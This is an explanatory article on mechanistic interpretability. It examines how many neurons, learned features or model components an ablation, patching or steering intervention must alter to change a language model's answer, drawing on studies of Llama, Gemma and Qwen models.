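# How many units a causal intervention needs to change a language model's behaviour, in dense and sparse networks

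## What is counted when an intervention changes a model

A language model produces each word through a long series of additions and multiplications, and a researcher with access to the model can overwrite any intermediate result while it runs. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, relies heavily on experiments of this kind. The researcher alters some internal units, runs the rest of the model as usual, and checks whether the answer changes. These experiments usually yield a count of the altered units, which ranges from one neuron to many thousands in published work.

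Part of that spread comes from counting different things, so a single behaviour can have counts of 257, 23 and 1. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. This takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method picked out 257 neurons with high scores for their contribution to the output. From these, the researchers chose 23 by hand for their especially meaningful descriptions. On a set of 50 such questions, they also found one neuron whose rescaling was enough, in most cases, to make the state the model's top output instead of the capital.

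### The parts of a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds to it, which is the only way layers pass information to one another.

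Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). The attention block consists of heads that work in parallel, each of which copies information from the residual stream at one token to the residual stream at another. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a head might carry something about Dallas forward to the final "is", where the answer has to appear. The MLP block then works on each position separately. In most recent models it is a gated MLP; *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. For an input vector x it computes

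$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,\mathbf{x}) \odot (W_{up}\,\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{down}\,\mathbf{h}.$$

The matrices W hold weights, which training has fixed. The entries of **h** are activations, which the model computes anew for each token. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron is one entry of **h**. The last step, the down-projection, sums the neurons' contributions and adds them to the residual stream. Neuron *i* contributes a fixed direction, column *i* of W_down, scaled by its activation. Altering one neuron changes one term in a long sum, but later layers take that sum as input, so the effects can spread.

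Five models of two to four billion parameters in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, but only 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks. Depending on the model, 200 units are therefore less than 0.1% of the neurons but between about 17% and 85% of the heads and blocks.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

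### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" can mean that few units are active on a given token, that few weights are nonzero, or that the model uses few of its experts at a time. Any of these might affect how many units an intervention needs, and they are easy to confuse.

Activation sparsity is measured separately for each token. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) defines it as 1 − k/n, where n is the number of neurons in an MLP and k is the number kept for that token, with the others set to zero. Keeping 1,000 of 10,000 neurons gives a sparsity of 0.9, and the next token may keep a different 1,000. Weight sparsity is the share of entries in the weight matrices that are exactly zero, and it does not depend on the input. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and the other experts are not run for that token. Within a chosen expert,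 every weight can be non-zero and every neuron can be active.

The effect of a given sparsity percentage depends on the kind of sparsity. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) compared two ways of making Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B "50% sparse". Keeping only the half of the neurons with the largest gate values for each token consistently preserved performance better than established methods that permanently delete half of the weights.

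A unit's activation frequency is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which that unit is active. Its mean across a layer equals the mean share of the layer's neurons active per token, so if 10% of the neurons are active on the average token, the mean activation frequency is also 10%. The mean would be the same whether every neuron fired on a tenth of all tokens or a tenth of the neurons always fired and the rest never did.

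The activation function SiLU almost never returns an exact zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as "active". A gated model's activation frequencies depend on that threshold, and studies that use different thresholds can't be compared directly. The older function ReLU turns every negative input into an exact zero, so researchers can count the zeros instead. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports no sparsity for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU, and 80% zeros after a switch to ReLU with further training. It also reports many dead neurons, whose input weights are so close to zero that they rarely or never activate.

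### Ways to alter a unit

Suppose a researcher has picked a few neurons that are active at the end of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and seem to represent Texas. The researcher can intervene on them in five common ways.

- Zero ablation sets the neurons to 0, so that their terms drop out of the sum. If the answer depended on them, "Austin" loses ground.
- Mean ablation sets each neuron to its average over many prompts. This removes whatever was particular to Texas and keeps what the neuron contributes all the time.
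- Resampling writes in the values that the neurons take on some other prompt, say "The author of Hamlet is".
- Patching also writes in values from another prompt, but one chosen for its answer. With "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" as the source, the output should move towards "Sacramento".
- Steering adds to the activations or multiplies them, for instance by 2 or by −2. The size of the push is the dose.

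Activation patching has different names in different papers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a version of the Oakland experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. Their units were learned features, entries in a dictionary trained to re-express the model's activations. When they suppressed the group of features for Texas and activated the California features they had found on the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for Dallas without activating others, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

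The result can depend on which of these interventions is used. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 selected neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B while it answered multiple-choice questions about capitals. This reduced the correct answer's lead over the other option by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing had removed a steady background signal that the answer relied on. There was no sign that the neurons held information about the particular country.

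Setting a neuron to zero can disrupt later layers if its activation is normally far from zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally regard zero ablation as unprincipled unless zero is the unit's default value, as it is for learned features. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a stripped-down model had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), subsets that scored accuracies of 0.14 to 0.68 with everything else set to its mean lost almost all of that accuracy in the larger models when everything else was set to zero.

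### Margin, flip and a toy example

Researchers usually measure whether an answer has changed using the margin, which is the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of a named alternative, here "Austin" minus, say, "Texas". An intervention flips the answer when it makes the margin negative. Exact ties are common when a model runs in low-precision arithmetic, and Yavuz does not count them as flips. The margin compares only two tokens, so after a flip a third token may still have a higher logit than both.

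Suppose the margin is 6 logits, and zeroing neurons A to E one at a time lowers it by 2.5, 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. If these effects simply added up, zeroing the four strongest neurons would lower the margin by 6.5 and flip the answer. But joint effects are often smaller than the sum. In groups of 12 patched neurons in three small models, Yavuz found that the joint effect of a subset averaged about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects. Suppose, then, that A and B are partly redundant, so that zeroing B lowers the margin by only 1 more once A has been zeroed.

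| Neurons zeroed | Effect of the newest neuron alone | What it adds here | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 6 |
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Intervening on four neurons reduces the margin to 0.5, and adding the fifth reduces it to zero, which is a tie. No set of these five candidates flips the answer, even though intervening on all five removes the model's entire preference for "Austin". Adding a sixth candidate with an effect of 0.1 would produce a flipping set of six neurons. The size of the smallest flipping set therefore depends on which units were tested.

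A larger change to each neuron can lower the count. Setting a neuron to the negative of its normal value changes it twice as much as setting it to zero. If the effects also double, which real effects may not, A and B together remove 7 logits, and two neurons are enough. At three times the original change, if the effects scale in proportion, A alone removes 7.5 logits, and one neuron is enough. The count can also fall when the neurons are still set to zero but the model is less sure on the prompt. With a margin of 3 logits and the same effects, zeroing A and B is again enough.

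The model's internal organisation was the same in the versions where no set of neurons flipped the answer, where two neurons did, and where one did. Real prompts show some of the same dependence on margin. In Yavuz's experiments, the four questions that a full group of 12 neurons could not flip all had margins of at least 4.6. A count is hard to interpret unless the margin and dose are reported with it.

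### Three counts that need not agree

The size of the smallest flipping set is one count. Papers also report how many units they had to remove to destroy a behaviour, and how many units reproduce it when everything else is ablated. A set of the reproducing kind is a circuit, and its size is the circuit size. (Scores called completeness and faithfulness grade how thoroughly removal destroys a behaviour and how well a circuit reproduces it.)

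The word "sufficient" is used in more than one sense. Li and Subramani call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses "sufficiency" to mean that components can flip a decision by themselves.

Redundancy is the simplest reason the counts differ. Suppose any one of ten neurons is enough to keep "Austin" as the model's top answer. Keeping one and ablating the other nine preserves the answer, so the circuit size is one, but destroying the answer requires removing all ten. If the answer depends on all ten neurons, the circuit has ten members and removing any one destroys the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, derive the general rule for connections between components. The smallest set that reproduces a behaviour contains every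 connection into each AND gate and one connection into each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains one connection into each AND gate and every connection into each OR gate. Where contributions add up, both sets contain every connection.

OR gates occur in real models. Researchers have found backup attention heads that compensate when an ablation disables the usual ones, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. The ablated head then appears to matter less than a third as much as it normally does. Mueller points out that testing one unit at a time systematically misses causes that are each sufficient alone, since removing any one of them changes nothing.

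A flip can also take far fewer units than a circuit has, because a patched activation already contains the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the model is run on random words, setting this one neuron to the value it had on the real prompt is enough to bring back "Prize". But the neuron had that value only because the head had copied "Nobel", so a circuit that must work from the prompt has to include the head too.

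Flipping an answer also differs from destroying it because a flip can come partly from raising the alternative's logit. Yavuz's patched groups lowered the answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the alternative's by 4.1. Groups chosen for zero ablation lowered the answer's logit more, by 5.4, and raised the alternative's less, by 2.7.

The disagreement also appears in real models. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, a 2026 study of adapting models to low-resource languages, tested sets of attention heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, first keeping only the heads in a set and then removing them. For several languages, a comparison set scored highest when kept alone, but removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study attributes this either to other heads duplicating the work or to interference that disappears when those heads are ablated.

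Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient, without claiming it is the smallest, so most published circuit sizes are upper bounds.

### Why the number matters

The count determines how much someone has to understand to explain a model. A person can study four neurons one by one, but Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a human to interpret easily. Yavuz argues that a small flipping set proves that some sufficient intervention exists but does not describe the mechanism the model needs.

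People who edit models hope that changing fewer units will disturb fewer other abilities. That holds only if the units have few other functions, which the count alone can't establish. Li and Subramani removed the circuits for six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions, and measured the damage to each task. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did, or by 5.4 points more with a second method of finding circuits. Someone who tested only addition could have concluded that a small part of the model handles addition, without discovering that nearly every other task uses that part too.

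Individual neurons did better on this test, since removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons. But the neurons involved differed widely between examples of the same task, which is a separate problem for the claim that a behaviour is localised. In the median case, only about 4% of the neurons in a single example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples.

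## Choosing the unit: neurons, layer outputs or learned features

A researcher has to choose a unit before counting how many are behind a behaviour. In a single MLP block, the units could be the neurons, the coordinates of the down-projection's output vector, or learned features from a dictionary trained on that vector. All three describe the same computation, but the counts can differ by a factor of 100.

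### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues compared these units on a simple grammatical task, in which the model reads the start of a sentence and has to continue with a verb that agrees with the subject. The test sentences come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper on circuits made of learned features. They follow four templates, and each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number and so needs a different verb.

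| Template | Sentence and verb | Partner and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

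For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose the units and 40 others to test them. They scored every unit by its estimated contribution to the margin between the correct verb form and the incorrect one. They kept the *k* units with the highest scores and set all other units of the same kind to their means. Then they ablated the chosen units and kept the rest. They repeated this for many values of *k* to find how large a circuit has to be.

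Two scores grade the result. Let m(C) be the margin when only circuit C keeps its normal activations, m(C̄) the margin when C is ablated and the rest is intact, m(M) the margin of the whole model, and m(∅) the margin with every candidate unit ablated. With averages taken over the test pairs,

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C)-m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)-m(\varnothing)]},\qquad \text{Completeness}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)-m(\varnothing)]}.$$

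A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the model's full average margin, and 0 means that it does no better than ablating everything. The ideal completeness is 0, which means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate. A completeness of 1 means that removing the circuit does no damage. For example, if the average margin is 5 logits in the whole model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit kept and 1.4 with only the circuit removed, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

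Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. About 200 neurons, chosen with the better of two ranking methods, brought both scores close to ideal. That is about 0.04% of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

The number of distinct neurons may be lower still, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position. In their circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 of layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so they count it as three units where most other people would count one. At the first two positions, the circuit's units are generally middle-layer neurons that track whether the noun is plural. At "cars", they are neurons in very late layers that track whether the coming verb is singular or plural.

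### Why outputs need so many more units

Suppose one neuron is solely responsible for some answer. Its column of the down-projection spreads its contribution over thousands of output coordinates, so the same effect involves one unit if we count neurons and thousands if we count output coordinates. Each of those coordinates carries only a small part of the effect, mixed with contributions from every other active neuron.

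The SiLU nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' values would change what the block computes. In contrast, rotating the coordinate system of the residual stream would leave the model's predictions unchanged if the matrices that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match, so there is little reason for any one coordinate of the block's output to mean something by itself. Researchers call coordinates privileged, as the neurons are here, when the architecture makes the model's own variables more likely to line up with them.

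Arora and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the distribution of scores fits it. Neuron scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so the top-scoring neurons captured more of the effect per unit. High-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, whereas high-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Each layer has more neurons than output coordinates, so a shortage of candidates can't explain the smaller count.

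Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features treated MLP outputs as the neurons, which made neurons look like much worse units than they are.

### How a better ranking shrank the count

Patching each neuron at each position would take a separate run of the model for every combination. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the margin would change if an activation changed slightly. Arora and colleagues tried two such methods.

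Integrated gradients, in the version they used, compares a unit's activation v(x) on the sentence with its activation v(x′) on the partner sentence. It moves the activation from the second value to the first in *n* steps, computes the gradient of the margin at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}(v)\approx \Delta v\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v=v(x')+\frac{i}{n}\Delta v},\qquad \Delta v=v(x)-v(x').$$

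If a neuron's activation is 1 on "The parent" and 5 on "The parents", and the margin rises by an average of 0.2 logits per unit of activation between them, the neuron's score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The method averages the gradient because the gradient at a single point can understate a neuron's effect. A neuron may raise the margin a lot as its activation increases towards 5, but have a gradient near zero at 5. However, averaging requires a separate backward pass for each step between the two activations (Arora and colleagues used ten), and the estimates are noisy in deep models.

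RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that gives the same output on the prompt at hand:

1. Each normalisation step divides its input by a number that depends on that input. RelP freezes the divisor at its current value.
2. Attention heads average information over earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the text. RelP freezes the weights.
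3. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP freezes the factor.
4. A gated MLP still multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and RelP halves the gradient that passes through this product.
5. The score is the resulting gradient times Δv.

The halving prevents double counting. If the two quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. Without the halving, a contribution would double every time it passed through an MLP block.

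These simplifications affect only the ranking, since Arora and colleagues tested the chosen circuits on the original model. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. With RelP, that difference disappeared, and the neuron circuits contained about 200 neurons. The model, unit and test were the same for both methods, so the larger circuits included some neurons only because integrated gradients had ranked them badly. Like most published circuit sizes, 200 is an upper bound.

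Independent evidence supports RelP as an estimate of real patching. *RelP* (2025) compared it with attribution patching, a simpler gradient method, on 100 prompts in eight models, and found RelP more accurate, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Its advantage may be smaller for coarse units. On a benchmark of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for RelP in Llama 3.1, the same as for the best existing method.

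Neurons kept their advantage over layer outputs when Arora and colleagues chose units by comparing each activation with zero instead of using partner sentences. Whether they counted units or the connections among them had a larger effect on the count. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### Learned features and the part they miss

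A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to turn an activation vector into a long list of feature activations, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the vector from them. The rebuilding is imperfect:

$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

Here **b** is a fixed offset, f_i is the activation of feature *i*, **d**_i is the direction that feature contributes, and **ε** is the error term, the part of the vector that the dictionary does not capture. Splitting the vector into neurons leaves no error term.

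The error term makes it hard to compare the two counts. Following the usual procedure, Arora and colleagues let it enter a circuit as a single unit whenever its score was high enough, but that one unit can change every coordinate of the layer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* states that such errors can't be fairly compared with neurons, and also gives results with them removed. In Llama, neuron and feature circuits were about equally small and equally faithful, but error terms may have helped the feature circuits in a way the count doesn't reflect.

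Arora and colleagues repeated the paired experiment in Google's Gemma 2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output circuits, and close in size to circuits from SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 features. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with a 16,000-feature SAE. The total number of features in the SAE made little difference to circuit size.

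The two counts may agree partly because many learned features are nearly the same as individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP block's mapping from input to output. They looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

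Learned features can vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting points and looked for features that closely matched across runs. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a strong match in the second run. In a dictionary of a million, only about 22,000 did, or roughly 2%. Some features in a 50-feature circuit may therefore be specific to one training run of one dictionary, whereas anyone with the model can look up the neurons in a 50-neuron circuit.

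They also built a model that kept only the most active neurons at each token. Its predictions were poor until they trained a linear correction for the output. With the correction, its predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a dictionary captures apparently has little influence on the model's next-token predictions.

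### Steering with 100 to 1,500 features

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether steering with more features has a greater effect. They used Gemma-2-2B and an SAE of about 65,000 features on the residual stream at layer 14. They ran the model on contrasting texts, such as toxic and non-toxic sentences, and scored features by how differently they behaved on the two. They then combined the top *k* features into one vector, weighting each by its average activation, and added the vector to the residual stream.

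The experiments used from 100 to 1,500 features (*k*), in steps of 100, and four scoring methods. The three tasks were getting the model to rely on the supplied text instead of its own memory, to write positive reviews, and to avoid toxic continuations. No method kept improving as features were added, and for most, success rose quickly at first and then levelled off or declined.

Poor ranking explains part of this. With *k* fixed at 100, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of the 32 random draws beat the original top 100. A feature can fire on a concept without doing much to produce it, so differences in activity are an imperfect guide to how well a feature steers the model. In a separate test on toxicity, selecting ten times as many features lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending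 on the scoring method. The baselines in that test are lower than those the paper reports elsewhere for the same task, so I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

The steering vector is a weighted sum of features, so adding features changes its length as well as its direction. A sweep over *k*, the number of features, therefore doesn't separate the effect of using more features from the effect of a change in steering strength. A high success rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2-7B, one method scored unusually well at avoiding toxicity because the model had stopped producing meaningful text.

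Liu and colleagues attribute part of the ranking problem to feature splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features score high and others low, although they may steer equally well. When they gave some of the *k* places to close neighbours of high-scoring features, success rose in all 12 comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, usually by about a point or less. Splitting also complicates counting, because the number of features for a concept depends on how finely the dictionary divides it.

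They also tried a vector with no feature selection, the average difference between activations on the contrasting texts. It succeeded on 42% of the sentiment examples, against 44% to 50% for the four original feature-based methods. On the task of following the supplied text, it did slightly better than all four. One could correctly count that vector as a single direction or as a change to every coordinate in the layer.

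### The case for learned features

The main argument for learned features starts from superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own combination of the two activations. The combinations overlap, but this does little harm when the concepts rarely occur together. In such a model, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Counting the neurons changed by an intervention would then overstate the number of meaningful parts it changes, while a good dictionary of learned features would give each concept its own unit.

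Evidence suggests that dictionaries do this for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best detected each. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons in dense models. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when only their strongest activations counted, but noticeably less interpretable over their full range of activations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, crowdworkers likewise rated learned features significantly more interpretable than neurons.

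Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested whether interventions work better on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than on the model's original units. They tried to remove one concept, such as a news category, while preserving the model's performance on others. Damping activations according to how typical they were of the target concept worked better on SAE features in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the selected units to zero worked better on SAE features in only 19 of 40. Circuit counts usually come from replacing activations completely, which is closer to setting them to zero than to damping them.

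Fereidouni and colleagues use the coordinates of a layer's hidden state as their baseline neurons, not the units in the privileged basis inside the MLP. Their result therefore doesn't measure the advantage of learned features over MLP neurons, which may well be smaller.

### What a small neuron count leaves open

A neuron can matter for an answer without being easy to understand. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose contribution almost perfectly separated sums ending in 1 from all other sums. They could count the neuron once they had found it, but its automatically generated description was about the word "and" before lists, so someone relying on that description would have missed its role in addition.

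The count also includes only the kind of unit being tested. In a circuit of 200 neurons, the attention heads still carry information between words but are not counted. Some studies also leave out early layers. *RelP* excluded the first third of each circuit from evaluation because early components tend to process specific words that may not recur in the test sentences.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller set, six neurons in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of ablation by KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move further from their original values. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping them and ablating nearly all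 of the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers gave 0.053.

"Nearly all" covers four more neurons, which the researchers also kept because they are important on a large share of all prompts. Three of the four are among the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand from their capital-city circuits because they were always active. The circuit has ten neurons if these four count as part of the behaviour and six if they don't.

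Agreement and the use of "an" are also regular, frequent patterns that may suit neurons unusually well. Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of up to 128 neurons using ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and tested the groups on ten million more. They counted a prompt as explained if removing a group changed the model's prediction, and keeping the group while ablating nearly all other neurons in the tested layers largely preserved it. Only 10.3% of prompts passed for at least one layer, and 3.3% for at least twelve of the model's 32 layers. The remaining prompts may depend on computations spread over many more neurons, or on small groups that the search missed.

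## Finding and checking the smallest set that changes one answer

The circuits for verb agreement and for "an" cover a whole class of sentences, but researchers also use groups of neurons to change a model's answer to one particular question. Yavuz describes an example from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire in which Cammarata argues that people can understand most neurons in language models without first training a dictionary of features. In the example, Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, correctly answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the lion who kills the hero's father. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero's own name, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers instead, that probability was 0.91.

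The experiment shows that the 18 neurons matter for the answer, but not that the change needed all 18 or that no other neurons could have produced it. According to Yavuz, Goodfire's write-up doesn't report how the researchers chose the size of the group, how they removed the neurons or what smaller groups would have done. Yavuz studied these questions in models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, because the 32-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory. Yavuz also chose new neurons, so the results are not direct evidence about Goodfire's 18.

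### Choosing prompts and ranking neurons

A patching experiment needs a source prompt as well as the question under test. Yavuz wrote 20 two-hop questions, in which the model has to find one fact and use it to look up another. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", it has to get from the film to Simba, the bridge between the two facts, and then from Simba to Scar. The source prompt asks only for the bridge ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Patching copies some of the activations from that prompt into the model as it processes the full question. The answer flips if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

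A flip means little if the model couldn't already answer the question, so Yavuz kept a question only if the model got both single facts and the full question right, with a margin of at least 1 logit. That left 11 of the 20 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. The models knew nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the full questions correctly. They often gave the bridge instead, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Patching therefore pushes the models towards a mistake they already tend to make, and an arbitrary wrong answer would probably be harder to produce.

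The next step is to estimate how much each neuron would matter if patched. Let a_i be neuron *i*'s activation on the full question, a_i^source its activation on the source prompt, and m the margin. Then

$$\text{estimated drop in margin from neuron } i=\left(a_i-a_i^{\text{source}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

This is attribution patching, the simpler method that RelP improves on. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the prompts and the margin is sensitive to that activation. Scoring every neuron requires only one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

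Yavuz then patched each of the 300 highest-scoring neurons alone and measured the effect, because a gradient at a single point can give a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. Yavuz chose as candidates the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Including the second six kept the selection from automatically excluding neurons that are weak alone. Yavuz did all the patching at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

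### Testing every subset

Yavuz measured the margin for all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons, including the empty one. This quickly becomes impractical for larger groups. Goodfire's 18 neurons have 262,144 subsets, and there are about 331 million ways to choose four neurons from 300.

For longer lists, researchers can add neurons in order of rank until the answer flips, or add whichever neuron lowers the margin most at each step. Both shortcuts can give a count that is too high. Suppose the margin is 4 logits, and patching neurons A, B and C separately lowers it by 2.5, 2.3 and 2.1. A's effect partly overlaps with the effects of the other two, so A and B together lower the margin by only 3.2, and A and C by 3.4. B and C together lower it by 4.4. Both searches start with A, the strongest neuron, and need all three neurons to flip the answer. Testing every subset would show that B and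 C are enough.

A flipping set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also causes a flip. Removing one neuron at a time isn't enough to check this, because some neurons may work against the flip. Removing either of two neurons might undo the flip, while removing both might preserve it. Yavuz's original code tested only single removals, but the published results use a corrected check.

Rounding also affects the count. The models ran in a 16-bit number format, and when Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets per question with different computational settings, the largest change in the margin was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. A subset that barely flips an answer in one run might therefore not flip it in another. Yavuz also originally counted exact ties as flips for subsets, and correcting this changed the sizes of three minimal sets. The reported sizes could easily be off by a neuron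 in some cases.

### How many of the twelve neurons were needed

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer then begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set for each flipped question | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
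| Flipped questions with two flipping sets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Across the three models, patching the full group flipped 28 answers. One neuron was enough for 8 of these, and four or fewer were enough for 21. The *Lion King* question took four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

These numbers are the smallest among subsets of the 12 candidates. A smaller set might exist elsewhere in the model, especially one whose members have little effect unless patched together. The search is less likely to have missed a single neuron that flips the answer alone, because Yavuz patched 300 neurons individually and kept the strongest. If any of the 300 could flip it alone, the candidates would almost certainly include one that does.

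The flips usually also showed up in the generated text. With the 12 neurons patched, Qwen answered "France" when asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and "Kenya" when asked which continent Nairobi's country is on. Other cases were less clear, so one has to read the generated text to see what a flip did to the whole answer. When asked for the country of the city where the Beatles formed, the patched model wrote "Liverpool, England", which begins with the bridge but still contains the right answer. On a question about Einstein's country of birth, the model began a sentence with "Albert Einstein was", which Yavuz did not count because it starts with "Albert".

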